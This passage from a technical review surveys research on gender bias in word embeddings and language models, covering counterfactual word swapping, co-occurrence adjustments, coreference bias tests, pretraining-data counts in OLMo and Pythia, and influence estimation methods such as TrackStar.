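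The second row limits what this method can reveal about explicit pairs. A complete swap matches every chain from "he" to "science", however long, with an equal chain from "she". It therefore balances both direct and indirect links, and cannot separate their effects. A test of explicit pairs alone would swap gendered words only in passages that contain a measured science or arts word, so "He became an astronomer" would stay unchanged.

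Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made this kind of swap in a language model's training data, changing pronouns only in documents that mentioned certain professions. They concluded that existing methods for finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases.

### Swapping names as well

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) made two changes to the method. They swapped the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half instead of adding a copy of the corpus. They also swapped first names, using 2,500 men's and 2,500 women's names from U.S. Social Security records. They paired names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender, because pairing "James" with a rare name such as "Sybil" would have made "Sybil" the new link to male contexts.

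They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a collection of news text, and calculated WEAT effect sizes:

| Change to the text | Science and arts, Gigaword | Science and arts, Wikipedia | Career and family, Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| Swapped copy | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| Random swaps, including names | 0.48 | 1.37 | 1.45 |

The career test uses first names to represent gender, so it makes sense that swapping only words such as "he" and "she" did not help. The science test uses pronouns and family words, so its high scores on Wikipedia are harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that swaps are incomplete in practice. For example, "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) chooses between them with fixed rules based on the neighboring words, but its swap still leaves names unchanged.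 There may also be an improvement that the effect size does not reflect, since it can stay high even when the cosines hardly differ.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured indirect bias by repeating the cluster test and scoring it with the V-measure, which is 1 when the clusters match the original gender lean perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Random swaps with names reduced the score by 58 percent on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39 percent on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Adding the same names to hard debiasing reduced it by only 11 percent on Gigaword and 1 percent on Wikipedia.

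This is real progress, but it is smaller than it looks from the percentages. For two clusters of equal size, a V-measure of 0.420 means that about 86 percent of the words are still in the expected cluster. The Wikipedia result, 0.609, means about 92 percent, close to the 92.5 percent that Gonen and Goldberg found after hard debiasing. A classifier could still identify the original lean of 88.9 percent of the words on Wikipedia.

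Hall Maudslay and colleagues do not think the goal should necessarily be zero. "Engineer" and "car" may both lean male, but they are also related for reasons other than gender. Swapping preserved legitimate gender information better than hard debiasing. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", hard debiasing raised the error rate on Gigaword from 9.3 to 27.1 percent, while swapping lowered it.

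### Changing the counts between neutral words

George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, tried to correct links such as the one between "handsome" and "engineer". In their example, "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and a male engineer is three times as likely to be near "handsome". If writers mentioned male and female engineers equally often, "handsome" would appear near "engineer" less often:

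$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac23\cdot 3+\tfrac13\cdot 1}=\frac{6}{7}$$

Their method makes this kind of adjustment for each pair of words before training:

$$P(a,b')\approx P(b)\sum_{s}P(a\mid b,s)\,P(s)$$

Here b is the original word, b' is an imagined neutral version of it, a is the other word, and s records whether the surrounding text leans male, female or neither. The formula keeps the relationship between a and b within each kind of text, but replaces the gender balance of the text around b with that of the whole corpus.

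Most pairs of words have no pronoun nearby. George and colleagues therefore gave every word a score based on how often it appears near explicitly male or female words, then added up the scores of the surrounding words. A passage can count as male even if it contains no explicitly gendered word, so the correction itself uses indirect links.

They compared this method with random document swaps in GloVe, using ten training runs for each. In two of the tests below, stereotyped adjectives such as "forceful" and "sentimental" replace the gendered words. The numbers are median effect sizes:

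| WEAT test | Original | Random swaps | Adjusted counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and arts, with gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Male and female professions, with adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Science and arts, with adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Swapping reversed the association between science and explicitly male words but did not weaken the one between science and male-stereotyped adjectives. This is good evidence that balancing explicit gender words can leave indirect bias in place, if the remaining association is bias. "Sentimental" may be closer to "poetry" than to "physics" because poems are often sentimental. The adjusted counts helped more with professions than with science, and for science the adjusted scores overlapped considerably with the original ones.

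An experiment with invented words avoids this problem of meaning. George and colleagues added 32,000 sentences such as "he is a [adjective] [noun]" to three million real ones. Each invented adjective and noun had a male or female stereotype. An adjective and noun with the same stereotype appeared together 100 times, 90 of them with the matching pronoun. A pair with opposite stereotypes appeared together 60 times, half with each pronoun. Swapping pronouns would balance "he" and "she", but words with the same stereotype would still appear together more often than words with opposite stereotypes.

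The formula would remove that difference completely if it identified gender correctly and the corpus mentioned men and women equally often. A given female adjective makes up 7.5 percent of a female noun's adjectives in sentences with "she" and 2.5 percent in sentences with "he". The percentages are reversed for a male adjective, so both average 5 percent. In the actual embedding, the effect size between the invented adjectives and nouns fell only from 2.00 to 1.41. This could mean the correction was incomplete, but a high effect size does not prove that the remaining link was strong.

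In *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, Yang and Feng (2020) also targeted relations between neutral words, but they changed finished vectors instead of counts. They predicted each neutral word's vector from the vectors of 446 gendered words and subtracted the prediction. Clusters still matched the original gender lean of 94.1 percent of the words, down from 100 percent, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 90.6 percent.

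McGovern used the estimated influence of whole documents instead. The method gives less weight to co-occurrences in articles that raise the WEAT score and more weight to those in articles that lower it, then updates the vectors of the WEAT words. On Simple English Wikipedia, the effect size fell from 0.577 to 0.461 for science and arts, and from 1.04 to 0.964 for instruments and weapons.

This approach can reach articles that a filter for explicit pairs would miss, but it leaves out articles without any test word, as do the estimates it builds on. McGovern measured success with the same WEAT scores that the method is designed to lower, and noted that users would have to repeat the procedure for every other bias test. McGovern did not check whether gender clusters remained.

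### A test without gendered words

Cluster tests measure only the vectors, so they don't show how a program uses them. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, studied coreference resolution, which is working out which person a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced an earlier test, WinoBias, which checks whether programs do better when "he" or "she" matches the stereotype of an occupation.

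Dawkins used "they" instead, so the sentences contain no explicit gender word. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, so a female-stereotyped adjective describes someone in a female-stereotyped job. In "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the doctor. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program identified the right person in 64.2 percent of 4,096 sentences of the first kind and 46.8 percent of 4,096 of the second, a gap of 17.4 percentage points.

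Dawkins tested four debiasing methods. Two of them target indirect bias: RAN pushes apart neutral words that are close because of gender, and INLP repeatedly removes directions that a classifier could use to predict gender. Dawkins also trained the program on coreference data with gendered words swapped. The first three columns of numbers give gaps in percentage points, and the last gives the accuracy of a classifier that guesses the original lean of neutral words:

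| Vectors | With "he" or "she" | With "they" | With "they", after swapping | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 | 94.6% |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 | 99.4% |
| RAN | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 96.0% |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 | 74.8% |

Without swapping, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe closed most of the gap for sentences with "he" or "she" but did little or nothing for sentences with "they". The vectors show the same pattern. Hard debiasing reduced the average association between the female-stereotyped adjectives and explicitly female words from 0.069 to zero, but reduced the adjectives' association with female-stereotyped occupations only from 0.064 to 0.047.

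Swapping explicit gender words in the coreference data reduced the gap for most of the vectors, even though the test sentences contain none of those words. Explicit links can therefore contribute to bias in sentences that lack them. The increase to 27.0 for hard debiasing is a reason for caution, especially since Dawkins does not report how much the gaps vary between training runs. The program also used vectors from the contextual model ELMo, which Dawkins did not debias, and some of the remaining gap may come from those.

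The amount of recoverable gender information predicted the program's behavior poorly. INLP removed the most gender information, yet had the largest gap before swapping. GN-GloVe combined with swapping had the smallest gap, although a classifier could still recover the original gender lean of almost every word. Dawkins concludes that the practical reason for removing this information is still unknown.

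## Explicit mentions and measured influence in language model training data

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. To find the source of a model's gender associations, researchers often count how many times an occupation appears near words such as "he" and "she" in the training text. Counts of this kind would have missed some of the most influential New York Times articles, and researchers now apply them to collections thousands of times as large.

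Companies rarely publish their training text, so most of this work uses small open models. The main ones are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, whose training text is a public collection called the Pile. Developers usually pretrain a base model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and sometimes reward it for solving tasks that a program can check. A count of the pretraining text leaves out everything the model learns in the later stages.

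### Occupations and stereotypes in pretraining text

The most detailed comparison for gender is by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?* They searched Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus used to train the first OLMo models, for 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 documents for each. They looked in these documents for sentences containing the occupation and any of 15 female or 15 male words, and discarded texts with words for both genders. Then they prompted OLMo 7B with openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse" and classified its continuations the same way.

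In the text, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's outputs correlated strongly with these counts, but the female share was 8.5 percentage points lower on average in the outputs than in the text.

The gap between explicit mentions and measured influence can arise without indirect links. In "The nurse came in. She was tired," the words "nurse" and "she" are in different sentences, so a count by sentence misses the pair. A model trained on both sentences together can still learn from it. The word lists also omit first names, which often reveal a person's gender.

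Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed the link between counts and bias through training. They used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two standard tests made up of paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. For each pair, they used a sample of the model's pretraining text to compare the PMI of the key words in the stereotyped version with the PMI of those in the other version. They then checked whether the model showed a stronger preference for the stereotyped version when this difference was larger, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

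The correlation was absent before training but became significant by step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo, it stayed fairly stable through the later stages. OLMo 2 1B's bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent co-occurrences, which a model learns along with the rest of the language.

This is good evidence that explicit pairs carry information about a model's biases. It is weaker evidence that the pairs cause those biases, because words that appear together also tend to share neighbors. The study did not include a second-order count, which might have correlated with the scores just as well.

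Yahia and colleagues came closer to a causal test by comparing 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. When the data left out Reddit, gender scores were closer to neutral on both tests. But Reddit contains texts with both measured words, one of them, or neither, so we cannot tell which kind affected the scores.

One mixture of two collections also produced a higher stereotype score than either collection alone. Models trained only on Dolma rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 61.0 percent of StereoSet pairs, and those trained only on another collection, DCLM-Baseline, did so in 61.9 percent. With a mixture that was 75 percent DCLM-Baseline, the figure was 63.5 percent. Chance may account for part of the difference, since ten runs of a smaller model on identical data had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. Brunet and colleagues also had to deal with chance variation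 when they retrained GloVe.

### Disagreements between counts and outputs

An earlier study, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), found much less agreement. It counted how often 89 diseases appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of words for three gender groups and six racial or ethnic groups in the Pile. It then tested Pythia and Mamba models, trained only on the Pile, with ten sentence templates such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For each disease, it ranked the groups once by count and once by the probability the model assigned to the sentence. The study compares these two rankings but does not measure influence, since it does not trace any output to a document.

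For gender, men ranked first in the counts for 59 of the 89 diseases, and larger models followed the counts less closely than smaller ones. For race and ethnicity, Chen and colleagues describe the agreement on the top group as "generally poor", although they write in their introduction that counts and model outputs align. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the counts for 86 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people there for almost all of them. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both.

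Errors in the counts could explain some of this. White people ranked first for 87 diseases, but the program could not distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". The ranking also used raw counts, which favor common words, whereas Yahia and colleagues used PMI. This may be one reason the two studies reached such different results.

AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender related language* (2024) describes an experiment more relevant to indirect links. It used sentences whose words had very little correlation with gender in the pretraining data. Most of the 28 language models tested still strongly preferred one pronoun. They favored the male version of "The flight cancellation affected [pronoun]" but the female version of "[pronoun] plans adventurous vacations every year".

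Counting single words near pronouns would predict almost no preference here. A general preference for "he", which is more common than "she" in most text, could explain the first sentence but not the second. Indirect links might explain the second, or the whole phrase may suggest a kind of text in which women appear more often, such as a dating profile or a travel blog. A language model can respond to a combination of words even if none of them is associated with women on its own.

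### Changes in gender associations after pretraining

Later training can change a model's outputs so much that they no longer resemble the counts. Thaler and colleagues also tested two tuned versions of OLMo 7B, one fine-tuned on example conversations and one, called Instruct, with additional training on preferred answers. The numbers show how far the female share in the outputs was above or below the share in Dolma, in percentage points:

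| Occupations | Base model | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average for all sectors | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The first group includes physicists, chemists and astronomers. Dolma links these jobs mainly to men, but the Instruct model mostly portrayed people in them as women. Construction and repair jobs changed much less, so some stereotypes remained despite the general shift toward women.

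Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, checked whether counts in the later training data could explain such a shift. They asked OLMo 3 7B for short stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, and used another model to classify the gender in each story. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after training on checkable tasks. If half of the base model's characters were female, the share would rise to about 70, 73 and 76 percent, respectively.

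In the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, by contrast, mentions of most of the 15 occupations referred mainly to men. Female words were 7.7 percent more frequent than male words overall, but Gadhia and colleagues consider this difference too small to explain the change.

Explicit pairs therefore do not predict the direction of the shift, but it is too early to attribute the shift to chains of linking words. The largest change coincides with a change of prompt, since the base model received the opening of a first-person story to continue and the tuned models received an instruction to write one. The later increases do not coincide with a prompt change, but their confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the counts did not cover the data for those two stages. Fine-tuning could also teach models to write about women more often for every occupation. The order of the occupations suggests something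 like this, because carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

The first OLMo base model made most occupations more male than they are in U.S. employment figures, while the OLMo 3 base model made nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check more female. The models had different training data and the studies used different prompts, so comparing the results cannot show how much each contributed to the difference.

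### Answers that depend on the wording

The way a question is asked may also cause a mismatch between counts and outputs. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices rather than gender. They asked models to "choose a random popular butterfly", for example, and repeated the question 30 times. Then they put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

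A fine-tuned OLMo 3 model chose the monarch every time in the first test and 93 percent of the time in the second. Asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of cases, but in only 13 percent when the situation changed. Across 4,442 such questions and four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted under the new wording. Later training mostly added preferences that did not persist. In OLMo 3, these rose from 8.0 percent of questions in the base model to 38.9 percent after the last stage, while lasting preferences rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent.

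Comparing counts with the answers to one prompt could give a different result if the prompt changed. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem. Thaler and colleagues used 23 prompts for each model, and the type of prompt and the sampling settings together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in gender.

Vo and colleagues also searched the fine-tuning data for examples that might explain 1,590 of these preferences. An example had to contain the key words of the question and the model's answer. In one match, a user asks for a random big cat and the answer is "Tiger". The base model had preferred "Lion", but after fine-tuning the model preferred "Tiger". Such matches were rare, and Vo and colleagues think most preferences come from patterns spread over many examples.

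That is plausible, but the search only looked for examples where the question's words and the answer appeared together, so it would have missed any that influenced the model without an explicit mention. It also left out the pretraining text, where many of the lasting preferences probably began, because the base model already preferred the same answer in 62 percent of the strongest cases.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change a prediction

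Researchers have to estimate influence directly if they want to find influential documents without deciding in advance which words those documents must contain. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for facts in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located.

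Their method, TrackStar, is related to the influence functions that Brunet and colleagues used. It computes one gradient for the correct answer and one for every passage. It then reduces the weight of components that are large for most texts or most questions, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to length 1. The estimated influence of passage m on answer q is the dot product of the two results:

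$$I(m,q)=\bar G(m)\cdot\bar G(q)$$

A high value means that training on the passage would change the model in a similar direction to training on the answer itself.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two search methods that ignore the model: BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which compares text embeddings. To measure the real effect of a passage, they took the finished model, trained it for one more step on that passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this over the top ten passages for each fact:

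| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect. A second test used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. Sentences labeled with the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, and the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%.

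Some of the influential passages resemble indirect links. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage is about a different Alemayehu. Most of the top passages state the fact or share at least part of a name with it, so passages with neither side of the pair are less common.

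TrackStar's advantage comes partly from how the test works. Comparing gradients approximately predicts the effect of one more training step, which is what the test measures. The test also adds a passage at the end of training, whereas Brunet and colleagues removed articles and retrained. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect when added again at the end.

Chang and colleagues suspect that fewer of the top passages stated the most common facts partly because the model learned those facts early. If gender stereotypes also form early, as Yahia and colleagues found, gradients from the finished model may miss the documents it learned them from.

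Influence estimates can also be wrong. TrackStar's top passage for the city where Cadillac began was an unrelated podcast listing. An older method, TRAK, performed reasonably well when it had to find the right sentence among 300 others, but its score fell from 0.401 to 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view of influence.

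### How far the embedding result applies

GloVe learns only from a table of co-occurrence counts, so any similarity between words that never appear together must come from other counts or from chance in training. A language model has no such table and can use word order, grammar and the topic of a whole page, which its layers combine differently in each sentence. In a word embedding, the sentence "She became an astronomer, unlike her brother" counts as a link between "brother" and "astronomer" because the words appear near each other, but a language model can learn from the same sentence that the brother is not an astronomer.

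A gap between explicit counts and outputs is therefore harder to interpret in a language model than in an embedding. Still, as with embeddings, whether a document contains both measured words does not show how much influence it has. Chang and colleagues support this for facts, but there is little evidence for gender. The studies of gender in OLMo counted words without estimating the influence of documents, and the study that estimated influence did not measure gender.

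The most direct test would compare the effects of removing texts with both an occupation and a gendered word, texts with only one of them, and texts with neither. Each removal would require retraining the model with several random seeds and testing it with the same prompts. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns only in documents with explicit pairs.

The compute needed to check influence estimates by retraining is a serious obstacle. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for these checks. Smaller models may make such experiments practical. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on far less text acquire biases much as standard models do and respond similarly to established debiasing methods.
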